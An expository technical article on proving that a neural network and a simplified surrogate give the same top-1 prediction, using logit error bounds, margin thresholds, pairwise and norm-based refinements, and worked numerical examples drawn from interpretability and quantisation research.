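# Certifying a neural network's predictions from the margins of a simplified surrogate

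## Logits, margins and surrogate networks

Margin-based certification is a way to prove that a trained neural network (the original, *f*) gives the same answer at a particular input as a simpler network that stands in for it (the surrogate, *g*). An engineer can then run *g* alone and know which answer *f* would have given. The proof uses a limit on how far the scores of *f* and *g* can differ, and how far the top answer leads the others in *g*.

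Both networks are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as an image of a handwritten digit, and computes one score for each class in a fixed list, in this case the digits 0 to 9. Language models are also classifiers. Their input is the text so far, their classes are the tokens (words and fragments of words) in the vocabulary, and their scores rank the candidates for the next token.

### Logits, softmax and the margin

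The scores are logits. A logit can be any real number, and on its own it means little. Suppose a surrogate has three classes, A, B and C, and computes the logits (5.0, 3.2, 1.0) at some input *x*. Softmax, the usual way to turn logits into probabilities, raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class *i*. For the three classes the exponentials are about 148.4, 24.5 and 2.7, which sum to about 175.7, so the probabilities come out at 0.845, 0.140 and 0.015.

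Softmax preserves the ranking of the logits, because a larger logit always gets a larger probability. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels. For example, the logits (105.0, 103.2, 101.0) give the same probabilities as (5.0, 3.2, 1.0). The prediction therefore depends on the differences between logits.

The top-1 prediction is the class with the largest logit, here A. The margin is the largest logit minus the second largest, here 5.0 − 3.2 = 1.8. A margin of 1.8 gives A about six times the probability of B, because $e^{1.8}$ is about 6.05. Class C has no effect on the margin as long as it stays in third place.

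Some papers define the margin differently. *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2021) defines it as the logit of the correct class minus the largest of the other logits, which is negative when the network is wrong. If the correct class at *x* were B, this margin would be 3.2 − 5.0 = −1.8. The margin used in certification doesn't depend on the correct label and is never negative, so even a large one doesn't show that the prediction is correct.

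### What surrogates are and why people build them

A surrogate is a simpler network or formula used in place of the original network. One reason to build one is to understand the original. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to use a network's weights and internal activity to work out what algorithm it runs. The full set of weights is usually too complicated for this, so they simplify the network first and work out the mechanism from the simplified version.

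Two networks can compute the same outputs by different internal algorithms, so a researcher may find features and circuits in a simplified surrogate that the original network lacks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls this the proxy fidelity problem and gives the example of a search for "deception circuits". If a search of the surrogate finds none, researchers can conclude only that nobody found one in the surrogate. A margin certificate shows whether the two networks give the same answers, but it doesn't show whether they use the same internal algorithm.

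Other surrogates exist because the original network is too big for the hardware it must run on. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) is aimed at autonomous vehicles and robotic controllers, which have little memory and power. Developers compress the network to fit, and then need to know whether the compressed version still behaves like the one they tested.

The remaining motive is to prove how accurate a model is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained tiny transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs proves its exact accuracy but takes roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Four integers was the longest input for which this was feasible. A proof that used the models'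 structure needed only about 34 million operations and guaranteed 95.3% accuracy on average, compared with a true accuracy of 99.92%. Simplifying the object under study reduces the computation a proof needs, but it also makes the guarantee looser.

Most surrogates belong to one of four kinds.

- Truncated eigendecomposition of a bilinear layer. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input entry by entry and has no other nonlinearity, so any output score is a quadratic expression in the input, which splits into a sum of separate squares, and the surrogate keeps only the largest terms.
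- Low-rank factors. A singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices ordered by size, and the surrogate keeps the first few.
- Pruned or quantised weights. Pruning deletes the parts of a network that contribute least, and quantisation stores the numbers as low-precision integers.
- Polynomial replacements of nonlinearities. The surrogate has a polynomial wherever the original has a function such as ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs alone.

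The bilinear case is the cleanest to write down. For a vector *x* entering the layer and one chosen output, say the logit for the digit 3, there is a symmetric matrix *Q* with

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i \, (v_i^\top x)^2$$

where the $v_i$ are the eigenvectors of *Q* and the $\lambda_i$ its eigenvalues. The equation is exact. Approximation enters only when someone drops the terms with small eigenvalues, and then the error is precisely the sum of the dropped terms. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, did this to a classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images. Keeping 10 eigenvectors per digit, out of several hundred, cost less than 1% of accuracy.

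Low-rank structure can be just as pronounced. In the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, the matrix that mostly determines which integers a model attends to has one component about 620 times the size of the next. There is more than one way to build a polynomial surrogate. *NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) expands each activation function as a Taylor series and combines the results into one explicit polynomial for the whole network. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives the polynomial with the smallest average squared error, assuming that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians.

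### Three claims of closeness

People who say that a surrogate is close to its original may be making any of these claims:

1. Agreement on a test set: *f* and *g* have the same top-1 prediction on nearly all of some collection of inputs.
2. Closeness on samples: the logits of *f* and *g* differ little, on average, over some collection of inputs.
3. A worst-case bound: on every input in a stated domain, no logit of *g* differs from the corresponding logit of *f* by more than ε.

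Only the worst-case bound supports a proof about an input on which nobody has run *f*. The other two are measurements, often good ones, but they may not hold for inputs that weren't measured.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) shows how misleading test-set agreement can be. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets of 20 types. They simplified the second attention layer by projecting some of its internal vectors onto a few leading directions. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on strings whose nesting patterns matched those in training. On strings with unfamiliar patterns, the original still did almost perfectly, but the simplified model deviated from it considerably.

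A surrogate can also do better than the original network. When Friedman and colleagues forced all of that layer's attention onto the single highest-scoring position, the simplified model matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting than in training, where it did slightly better. Someone studying only the surrogate would have overestimated how well *f* handles deeper nesting. In a further experiment with models that predict the next character of computer code, the simplified models also diverged from the originals on programming languages absent from training. In one model, after a single attention head was simplified, agreement with the original on repeated words was 75% on familiar code and as low as 61% on unseen languages.

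In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) use agreement on samples to bound the original network's error rate. They take a surrogate whose error rate on new data they can already bound tightly, then measure how often it disagrees with the original on a fresh unlabelled sample. The resulting upper limit on the original's error rate holds with high probability over the draw of the data. Because the limit concerns an average over one distribution, it cannot guarantee that *f* and *g* agree on a particular input, and it no longer applies if the input distribution changes, as it did in the bracket experiments.

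Comparing two networks' logits on sample inputs gives more information than counting how often their answers match, and engineers do it routinely. The compression method in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Compression (HiReLC)* (2026) scores candidate networks early in its search by their mean squared logit error on a stored set of training batches. The final accuracy figures still come from fine-tuning and testing the compressed network itself, which is sensible because an average can hide a large error. For example, a logit that is exactly right on 9,999 inputs and off by 10 on one more has a mean squared error of 0.01.

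Belrose and Rigg report that quadratic surrogates explain over 95% of the variance in the outputs of a small MNIST classifier, measured on artificial data imitating MNIST. They also have some evidence that the resemblance extends beyond the data used for the fit. Removing four directions identified by the linear surrogate from the images pushed the original's accuracy below 50%, and the surrogates' accuracy fell by a similar amount. This result favours surrogates and is in tension with the bracket results. Perhaps the task explains the difference, since Friedman and colleagues found the widest gaps where a model must use one feature precisely, as in matching brackets. However, explaining 95% of the variance does not limit the error on any single image.

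The average squared logit error limits how many inputs can have a large error, and *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) uses this to derive a partial guarantee. If the expected squared logit error is $D_2$, at most a fraction $D_2/\varepsilon^2$ of inputs can have an error above $\varepsilon$. With $D_2 = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, that is at most 4%. On the remaining inputs, the network and its surrogate must agree wherever the margin exceeds $2\varepsilon$. This guarantees a rate of agreement but does not identify which inputs make up the 4%, and it is only as good as the estimate of $D_2$.

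Li and colleagues give the worst-case bound its formal shape. For a single output and a bounded domain $\mathcal{X}$, the surrogate passes if

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \; |f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon.$$

With several classes, the same condition applies to each logit. The error bound ε also depends on the domain of inputs. A quadratic surrogate may closely match a ReLU network on ordinary images, but the gap between them grows without limit as the inputs grow, because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. No finite ε therefore covers all inputs.

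Li and colleagues object that the condition is often too strict. A single bad input makes it fail, and it doesn't distinguish a compressed network that exceeds the bound on 0.5% of inputs from one that exceeds it on 10%. They relax it by requiring the bound to hold on at least a chosen proportion of the domain. The relaxed condition is too weak to certify individual predictions, since the input of interest may be one of the exceptions. It is better to shrink the domain, to a single input if necessary. *T3C* (2026) bounds the logit difference for one input at a time by following the effect of each compressed layer through to the output. In their later and longer paper on the same decomposition, *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Pearce and colleagues measure accuracy after truncation but don't prove a bound, though they remark that one could plausibly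 be derived from the omitted weights.

### Certificates, soundness and coverage

A certificate for an input is a proof that *f* and *g* have the same top-1 prediction there. An input can be certified if each logit of *g* is guaranteed to be within ε of the corresponding logit of *f* and the margin of *g* at that input is greater than 2ε. The margin must exceed 2ε because the leading logit and its rival can both be off by ε, in opposite directions.

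The surrogate's logits in the earlier example, (5.0, 3.2, 1.0), have a margin of 1.8. With ε = 0.5, the threshold is 1.0, so the margin exceeds it and *f* must choose A. With ε = 1.0, the threshold is 2.0 and the test fails. In that case *f* may well still choose A, but its logits could be (4.0, 4.2, 1.0), which would make it choose B.

A test is sound if it never passes an input on which the two networks disagree. A sound test may still fail inputs on which they agree. An input that passes is certified, and the coverage is the fraction of inputs certified under a stated distribution. Certification means that *f* and *g* give the same answer, which may be wrong. Coverage depends on the distribution, so a figure for clean photographs of digits may not hold for smudged ones. It also falls when more inputs lie near a decision boundary, the set of points where two classes tie for first place.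 The margin there is close to zero, and *Causal Mechanism Reduction* notes that no guarantee of small logit error can certify agreement at such points.

A sound test can still be useless. If the smallest provable ε is 40 and no margin exceeds 10, the coverage is zero and the bound is vacuous. Gross and colleagues give the extreme case, a "null proof" that requires no computation and establishes nothing. Another of their strategies replaced a matrix with low-rank factors and bounded the remainder using only the singular value decomposition. It guaranteed an accuracy of about 0.0003% for models that were right 99.92% of the time. A finer argument about the same matrix raised the guarantee to 63.3%.

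They trace much of the looseness to errors that look like noise. When nobody knows how such errors combine across the parts of a network, a proof has to allow for the worst combination, and this worst-case error can grow quickly even where the measured error is small. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (*Evaluating Explanations*, 2025) regard proofs of this type as a gold standard for judging explanations of networks, and list obtaining non-vacuous proofs for much larger models as an open problem.

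## The margin test and its proof

A few lines of algebra turn a proven error bound ε into a certificate. Let $f_i(x)$ and $g_i(x)$ be the logits that the original network and the surrogate give to class *i* at input *x*, and let $m_f(x)$ and $m_g(x)$ be the corresponding margins.

> Theorem. Suppose that $|f_i(x) - g_i(x)| \le \varepsilon$ for every class *i*, and that $m_g(x) > 2\varepsilon$. Then *f* and *g* have the same top-1 prediction at *x*, and $m_f(x) \ge m_g(x) - 2\varepsilon > 0$.

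For the proof, let *a* be the top class of *g* at *x* and let *j* be any other class.

1. The error bound for class *a* gives $f_a \ge g_a - \varepsilon$. At worst, the leader's logit is ε lower in *f* than in *g*.
2. The error bound for class *j* gives $f_j \le g_j + \varepsilon$. At worst, the rival's logit is ε higher.
3. Subtracting, $f_a - f_j \ge (g_a - g_j) - 2\varepsilon$.
4. No rival is closer to *a* than the runner-up, so $g_a - g_j \ge m_g$, and therefore $f_a - f_j \ge m_g - 2\varepsilon$.
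5. The right-hand side is positive by assumption, so $f_a > f_j$ for every rival *j*. Class *a* is the only top class of *f*, and its lead over every rival, including the runner-up in *f*, is at least $m_g - 2\varepsilon$.

The proof holds even if the runner-up in *f* is a different class from the runner-up in *g*, because line 4 holds for every rival. It assumes nothing about either network's architecture or how the surrogate was built. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues, 2026) traces the inequality to work from the 1950s by Luce and others on scores known only up to an interval of fixed width.

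The surrogate logits (5.0, 3.2, 1.0) from the earlier example have a margin of 1.8. If ε = 0.6, the threshold is 1.2 and the input passes the test. In *f*, the logit of A is at least 4.4, that of B at most 3.8 and that of C at most 1.6, so A's logit is the largest by at least 0.6. After softmax, the probability of A is at least 62% in *f*, compared with 84.5% in *g*. The test would certify this input for any ε below 0.9.

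The lower limit on *f*'s margin still holds when the test fails, but it is then uninformative, because $m_g - 2\varepsilon$ is zero or negative and a margin is never negative. Exchanging the roles of the two networks gives the upper limit, $m_f \le m_g + 2\varepsilon$. In the example, where ε = 0.6, *f*'s margin lies between 0.6 and 3.0.

### Why the threshold can't be lower

No proof that uses only *g*'s logits and ε can lower the threshold below 2ε. If *g* ranks A first and B second at some input with a margin below 2ε, we can build a third network *h* by copying *g*, lowering A's logit by ε and raising B's by ε. If the last layer of *g* adds a constant to each logit, as most do, this means editing two constants. Every logit of *h* is within ε of the corresponding logit of *g* at every input, but *h* ranks B above A at the original input.

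With ε = 1.0, the construction gives the logits (4.0, 4.2, 1.0) from the previous section. With ε = 0.9 the threshold equals the margin, and the construction gives (4.1, 4.1, 1.0), which is a tie.

The margin must be strictly greater than 2ε because a margin of exactly 2ε allows the logits of A and B to tie in *f*. Software commonly breaks ties by returning the class that comes first in the list, so if B came before A, *f* would predict B where *g* predicted A. Zhou and colleagues state the condition with "at least 2ε" because they leave the ranking undefined when scores tie, so an error that only produces a tie doesn't count as a change. A margin of exactly 2ε is also enough if every logit error is strictly less than ε. When the surrogate's own top logits tie, its margin is zero and the test fails for any ε.

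### What a failed test leaves open

A failed test doesn't establish whether *f* and *g* agree at *x*, because *h* shows only that some function within ε of *g* gives a different answer. The actual errors at *x* may be much smaller than ε, or they may shift the logits of A and B in the same direction and mostly cancel. Bounding the error in the difference between two logits makes use of this cancellation.

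Zhou and colleagues compared how often the margin test fails with how often the two models disagree. They rounded the weights of image and text classifiers to 4 bits, ran both versions, and recorded the largest logit error ε on each input. Between 9% and 26% of classification inputs failed the test because their margin was below 2ε, but the rounding changed the top-1 prediction on only about 3–6%. Since they measured ε on each input, a loose bound can't explain the difference. A proved ε is normally larger than the measured one, so it would add failures without adding disagreements.

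Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in retrieval, where a model ranks stored items by similarity to a query: 94–100% of queries failed the condition, but 33–46% got a new top result. In both settings, the two models agreed on most of the inputs that failed, so it is better to run *f* on those inputs than to assume a disagreement. When Zhou and colleagues sent the quarter of classification inputs with the smallest margins to the full-precision model, they recovered 85–93% of the accuracy lost to rounding, on tasks where the loss was at least half a percentage point.

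A failed test also narrows down which classes *f* can predict. If *f* ranks class *j* first, then *j*'s logit in *g* must be within 2ε of *a*'s, because otherwise *f* would rank *a* above *j* by the proof above. With ε = 1.0 in the example, only classes with a surrogate logit of at least 3.0 remain possible, which rules out C but not A or B.

Zhou and colleagues call the rivals on this list contenders, and the list can be long. When rounding changed a classifier's answer, the new answer was the old runner-up 82.2% of the time. In image retrieval, it was the old runner-up only 39.7% of the time and otherwise came from lower in the ranking. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) proposes returning a set of near-tied candidates instead of a single winner. If two lists of scores differ by less than ε, their sets are guaranteed to share at least one candidate.

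Line 4 of the proof holds whether or not the input passes the test, and it implies that no rival can lead *a* in *f* by more than $2\varepsilon - m_g$. So if an input narrowly fails, any rival that beats *a* in *f* does so by a small margin. In the example with ε = 1.0, the bound is 0.2, so even if *f* ranks B above A, it gives B at most 1.22 times the probability of A.

### Running the test

At run time, the test evaluates *g* once, finds its two largest logits, and compares their difference with 2ε. The only information it uses about the original network is the error bound ε, which must be proved beforehand.

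Setting the threshold by measurement instead gives a weaker guarantee. Zhou and colleagues ran both networks on a calibration set of unlabelled inputs, recorded how far quantisation moved the relevant score differences, and chose a threshold that this movement rarely exceeded. If new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set, the chance of accepting an input whose answer has changed is guaranteed to be at most a chosen α. On one image classifier with α = 10%, the answer had changed for 1.47% of the accepted inputs. With a proved ε, that figure would be zero on any distribution within the domain of the bound.

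Because the theorem concerns one input at a time, ε may vary with *x*, and the condition becomes $m_g(x) > 2\varepsilon(x)$. This helps when the surrogate is accurate on most inputs and poor on a few, but computing ε(*x*) without running *f* is difficult. The errors that Zhou and colleagues measured don't help, because measuring them requires running *f*, which already gives *f*'s prediction. The bound in *T3C* has a milder version of this problem. It includes the size of the original network's activations at the input to each compressed layer, so a test that never runs *f* also needs an upper limit on those activations.

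The inequality is often available without a value for ε. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) examines language models that answer a clinical question with one of two tokens, accept or reject, and applies the same reasoning to quantised versions. Quantisation does not change the decision if the gap between the two tokens' logits in the reference model exceeds the change in that gap, which is at most twice the largest logit change. The paper goes no further because it has no worst-case bound on the logit change for the networks it evaluated.

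The clinical paper uses the reference model's margin, which is equally valid. The hypothesis $|f_i - g_i| \le \varepsilon$ is symmetric in $f$ and $g$, so $m_f > 2\varepsilon$ also implies that the two networks agree. An input can pass one version of the test and fail the other. For example, if $\varepsilon = 1.0$, $f$'s logits are (5.9, 2.5, 1.0) and the surrogate's margin is 1.8, the input passes on $f$'s margin of 3.4 but fails on the surrogate's. Passing either version is enough to prove agreement, and any input with $m_g > 4\varepsilon$ passes both.

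Testing on *f* makes sense when *f* is available now and *g* will replace it later. *When Bits Break Recourse* (Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues, 2026) studies automated decisions where people who get an unfavourable outcome are also told what to change. A developer computes this advice with the full-precision model, then deploys a quantised version. If the full-precision margin at the input after the recommended change exceeds 2ε, where ε bounds the logit error around that input, the quantised model also gives the favourable decision.

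### Top-k sets

Some systems, such as language models that sample the next token from the *k* highest-scoring ones, use a shortlist instead of a single answer. The theorem extends to this case if the gap between the *k*-th and (*k*+1)-th largest logits replaces the margin. When that gap in *g* exceeds 2ε, both networks have the same set of top *k* classes.

The proof barely changes, and *PAGR* (2026), a paper on document retrieval for language models, gives it in full. Take any class *i* inside *g*'s top *k* and any class *j* outside it, and write $g_{(k)}$ for the *k*-th largest logit. Then

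$$f_i \ge g_{(k)} - \varepsilon > g_{(k+1)} + \varepsilon \ge f_j,$$

so no outsider can overtake an insider. The order within the set may still change. In the running example the gap between second and third place is 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2, so ε = 1.0 certifies that the top two classes of *f* are A and B, even though it can't certify which of them comes first.

A proof in *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Efficient Visual Document Retrieval* (2026) allows a different error bound for each item. The gap then needs to exceed only the sum of the largest bound inside the set and the largest bound outside it. Suppose A's logit error is at most 0.3 and every other logit's error is at most 1.2. The threshold for the top-1 prediction is then 1.5, and the example passes with its margin of 1.8. A single ε for all logits would have to be 1.2, which raises the threshold to 2.4, and the example would fail.

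*Hidden Cartographer* (2026), a paper on selecting training examples by estimated scores, shows that even when the gap is too small, choosing by approximate scores reduces the total true score of the chosen set by at most 2ε for each item wrongly left out.

In practice, the top-k version certifies far fewer predictions than the top-1 version. In the classifiers that Zhou and colleagues studied, the typical gap between first and second place was 2.4 to 5.4 times 2ε, while the gap at every lower rank was at most ε. They attribute this to training, which pushes the correct class above all the others but does not separate the others from one another. Even in classifiers that kept their accuracy, quantisation preserved the exact top-5 set on only 28–47% of inputs.

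### Close everywhere, different somewhere

The network *h* built above stays within ε of *g* on every input, but it changes the answer wherever *g* ranks A first with B less than 2ε behind. Shrinking ε makes that region smaller but doesn't necessarily remove it. A network's logits vary continuously with its input, so any path from an input that *g* labels A to one that it labels B crosses a decision boundary, where the margin test must fail.

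Agreement on every answer doesn't imply that the logits are close, either. Multiplying all of *g*'s logits by 10 leaves every top-1 prediction unchanged but turns (5.0, 3.2, 1.0) into (50, 32, 10).

Researchers who verify networks treat closeness of outputs and agreement on the predicted class as separate properties. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) call two networks ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by at most ε throughout a region of inputs, and top-1 equivalent if their predicted classes match throughout the region. On some regions around MNIST images, their checks of the two properties gave different results. They also proved that deciding top-1 equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard in the worst case as deciding ε-equivalence. Every known algorithm for either problem can take exponential time in the worst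 case.

Their experiments show why a margin has to accompany an error bound. Their tool can track a bound on the difference between two networks from layer to layer. On one set of MNIST problems, this raised the number of ε-equivalence proofs from 23 to 352. For top-1 equivalence on MNIST, it lowered the number slightly, from 895 to 885. Top-1 equivalence has to hold even where the reference network's top class has almost no lead over the runner-up, and there a difference bound of any appreciable size allows the predicted class to change.

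The proposed remedy is to require agreement only where the reference network gives its top class a softmax probability of at least δ. If one class has probability δ, every other class has at most 1 − δ, so the margin is at least $\ln(\delta/(1-\delta))$. For δ = 0.9 this is about 2.20, so the margin theorem covers every such input for any ε up to 1.09. Testing the margin directly certifies more inputs, especially when there are many classes. A token with a probability of 30% fails any confidence threshold high enough to make this bound positive, but if every other token is below 1%, its margin is above 3.4.

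### Agreement and correctness

A certified answer may be wrong. If *f* misclassifies a smudged 7 as a 1, a certificate at that image proves that *g* does too. *PAGR* similarly notes that, in retrieval, a systematically biased model can be perfectly stable.

Inputs with large margins tend to be easier, so certified predictions are often right. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests image classifiers with a statistical certificate that a prediction won't flip when the image changes slightly. This certificate covers changes to the input, not the use of a surrogate network. Certified predictions were correct 98.9% of the time, against a comparison figure of 82.6%, but about one in ninety was still wrong.

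Two models can be equally accurate and still make different predictions. Zhou and colleagues rounded the weights of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to 4 bits. The larger of two versions ranked the correct image first for 59.8% of captions before rounding and 59.1% after, but its top-ranked image changed for 24.6% of captions. About one in nine correct answers became wrong, and almost as many wrong answers became right. Yahyati and colleagues found a similar effect on a standard income-prediction dataset. After they applied a quantisation method designed to preserve accuracy, 12.1% of the recommended changes no longer produced the promised outcome. Their own method, which trains the quantised model to keep those decisions, cut the figure to 6.1% at matched accuracy and the same bit budget.

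## Sharper tests from errors between pairs of logits

The 2ε rule allows for a surrogate that overestimates the leader's logit by ε and underestimates a rival's by ε, but errors often don't follow this pattern. Suppose every logit is 1.0 higher in *f* than in *g*. In the running example, *g* has the logits (5.0, 3.2, 1.0), so *f* has (6.0, 4.2, 2.0). The two networks give identical probabilities, but ε is 1.0, so the threshold is 2.0 and the margin of 1.8 fails the test.

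### The spread of the errors

Write $e_i = f_i - g_i$ for the error on class *i*. For the surrogate's top class *a* and any rival *j*,

$$f_a - f_j = (g_a - g_j) + (e_a - e_j).$$

This equation is exact. It shows that the errors matter only through their differences, so an error common to all the logits cancels. The proof in *Causal Mechanism Reduction* uses the same equation but then replaces $e_a - e_j$ with its worst case, $-|e_a| - |e_j|$. This weakens the 2ε rule because the absolute values discard the signs of the errors.

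The most that any rival can gain on any leader is the spread of the error vector, its largest entry minus its smallest:

$$s = \max_i e_i - \min_i e_i.$$

Each logit's error lies between −ε and ε, so the spread *s* is at most 2ε. It equals 2ε only if one logit is off by +ε and another by −ε. This test certifies any input whose margin exceeds *s*, so it certifies every input that the 2ε rule does. For example, if the errors are (1.0, 0.9, 0.8), 2ε is 2.0 but *s* is 0.2.

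The spread *s* is also the 2ε threshold of a corrected surrogate. Adding the midpoint between the largest and smallest errors to all of *g*'s logits leaves its predictions unchanged and lowers its largest logit error to *s*/2. The midpoint can vary between inputs, and the test needs only a proven upper limit on *s*, not the midpoint itself.

### The pairwise test

The spread still charges every rival for the worst pair of classes. A sharper test gives each pair its own bound. Let $B_{aj}(x)$ be a proven upper limit on $e_j - e_a$, which is how much class *j* can gain on class *a* when *f* replaces *g*. The input is certified if

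$$g_a(x) - g_j(x) > B_{aj}(x) \quad \text{for every rival } j.$$

This follows from the equation above, because *a* leads *j* in *f* by at least $g_a - g_j - B_{aj}$, which is positive for every *j*.

In the running example, let ε be 1.0 and suppose we have a proven pairwise bound of 1.5 for A and B. A's lead of 1.8 over B exceeds 1.5, so the input passes, although it failed the 2ε rule. C doesn't need a pairwise bound because A leads it by 4.0 and no rival can gain more than 2.0 on A. In general, the test can compare the top class's lead over each rival with the smaller of that pair's bound and 2ε.

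The test has to check every rival, because the runner-up can pass while a lower-scoring rival fails. If ε were 2.5 and the best available bound for A and C were 4.5, the input would fail on C even though B, whose logit is much closer to A's, passes.

Pairwise bounds can also certify inputs that fail the 2ε rule even when ε is the exact largest error, as in the measurements by Zhou and colleagues. If each $B_{aj}$ were the exact value of $e_j - e_a$, the pairwise test would pass every input on which *f* puts *a* strictly first, and no others. If the test fails on such an input, it is because the bounds are loose.

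Only gains by the rival count, so the bound can be one-sided. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, go part of the way to this. They trained small networks to combine two permutations of five objects into one, a task with 120 possible answers. From each network's weights they built an idealised model, and they compared its margin in favour of the correct answer *a* with an upper limit on

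$$\max_{j \ne a} |e_j| - e_a.$$

This expression keeps the sign of the error on the correct class but takes the absolute value for the rival classes. If every logit of the trained network is 1.0 above its idealised value, the expression is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, so the shift does not raise the required margin. If every logit is 1.0 below, the expression is 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0, the same as 2ε. Dropping the absolute value would give zero in both cases.

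### Errors bounded in Euclidean norm

Many proofs bound the Euclidean norm of the error vector, $\|e\|_2$ (the square root of the sum of the squared errors), instead of its largest entry. If $\|e\|_2$ is at most η, no single error can exceed η, so the 2ε rule applies with a threshold of 2η, but the threshold can be lower.

The difference $e_j - e_a$ is the inner product of *e* with a vector that has 1 in position *j*, −1 in position *a* and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, so

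$$e_j - e_a \le \sqrt{2}\,\|e\|_2 \le \sqrt{2}\,\eta.$$

The threshold is lower than 2η because two logits can't both be off by η if the whole error vector has length η. At worst the leading logit falls by $\eta/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71η, and its rival rises by the same amount, so the margin shrinks by $\sqrt{2}\,\eta$. With η = 1.0 the threshold is 1.41, and the running example passes. It would pass for any η up to about 1.27, compared with 0.9 under the 2η threshold.

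*T3C* bounds its logit drift in this norm, so its bound can be used with the factor √2. But the bound can't support a proof as it stands, because the paper states it for inputs in a calibration set and uses three to five steps of power iteration to estimate how much later layers amplify an error. Power iteration approaches the largest singular value of a matrix (the most it can stretch a vector) from below, so the computed drift may be smaller than the true one.

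The factor √2 is an improvement only when η is about as small as ε. If all ten logits of a digit classifier are off by ε in either direction, the Euclidean norm is $\sqrt{10}\,\varepsilon$ and the threshold is about 4.5ε, which is worse than 2ε. A shift common to all logits also inflates the norm, so it helps to subtract the average error first. The errors (1.0, 0.9, 0.8) have norm 1.57, which gives a threshold of 2.21. Subtracting the average of 0.9 leaves (0.1, 0, −0.1), which has norm 0.14 and gives a threshold of 0.2, here exactly the spread of the errors.

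### Differences between output-weight rows

Most classifiers end in a linear layer, which computes each logit as $w_i \cdot h + b_i$. Here *h* is the last hidden vector, $w_i$ is the row of output weights for class *i*, and $b_i$ is a constant. If the surrogate simplifies only the earlier layers, the two networks have the same output weights but different hidden vectors. Let δ be the difference between the hidden vectors, with length at most ρ. The constants cancel, the error on class *i* is $w_i \cdot \delta$, and

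$$e_j - e_a = (w_j - w_a) \cdot \delta \le \|w_j - w_a\|_2 \, \rho.$$

Bounding the two logits separately would give $(\|w_j\|_2 + \|w_a\|_2)\,\rho$, which is never smaller.

For example, let $w_A = (3, 1)$, $w_B = (3, -1)$ and ρ = 0.5. Each row has length 3.16, so each logit may be off by 1.58 and the 2ε threshold is 3.16. The difference between the rows, (0, −2), has length 2, so the pairwise bound is 1.0. The running example passes the pairwise test but fails the 2ε test. Both rows have first entry 3, so an error in the first coordinate shifts both logits equally and cancels when they are subtracted. If these rows pointed in opposite directions, the two thresholds would be equal. Lipschitz margins, which certify robustness to changes in the input, can use the same row differences.

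The right way to measure the row difference $w_j - w_a$ depends on how δ is limited. If each entry of δ is at most τ in absolute value, the bound is τ times the sum of the absolute entries of $w_j - w_a$, so anything the two rows share cancels. This cancellation is lost when the surrogate changes the output layer itself and the only known limit is that no weight moved by more than τ. The rows for *a* and *j* may then have moved in opposite directions, so the difference between their logits can shift by up to 2τ times the sum of the absolute entries of *h*.

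### The max row-diff trick

A proof may not need a separate bound for each pair. Gross and colleagues use what they call the max row-diff trick to compute a single bound on the spread without multiplying large matrices together.

They write the hidden vector as a row *u* and the output weights as a matrix *M*, with one row for each hidden unit and one column for each class. The output is the product *uM*. For each row *k* of *M*, let $r_k$ be its range, the largest entry minus the smallest. The trick is the inequality

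$$\max_{i,j} \big[(uM)_i - (uM)_j\big] \le \sum_k |u_k| \, r_k.$$

The argument has three steps.

1. The difference between outputs *i* and *j* is a sum over hidden units, $\sum_k u_k (M_{ki} - M_{kj})$.
2. A single pair of classes must serve for the whole sum. Letting each hidden unit choose its own worst pair can only make the total larger.
3. If $u_k$ is positive, the worst pair for unit *k* is the largest entry in its row against the smallest. If $u_k$ is negative, the worst pair is the same two classes the other way round. Both cases contribute $|u_k| \, r_k$.

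Suppose that a hidden vector with two units has error *u* = (0.5, −0.2), and that the rows of *M* are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 2). The logit errors are (0.8, −0.3, −0.4), with a spread of 1.2. The rows have ranges 2 and 3, so the trick bounds the spread by 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6, which is small enough to certify the running example. Bounding each logit error separately by summing absolute values gives 1.2, 1.3 and 0.4. The largest of these is ε = 1.3, so the threshold 2ε is 2.6, which is too large to certify the example.

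The trick is loose here because the first hidden unit contributes most to the gap between A and C, while the second contributes most to the gap between A and B. It is still shift-invariant for each unit, since adding a constant to a row of *M* doesn't change the row's range.

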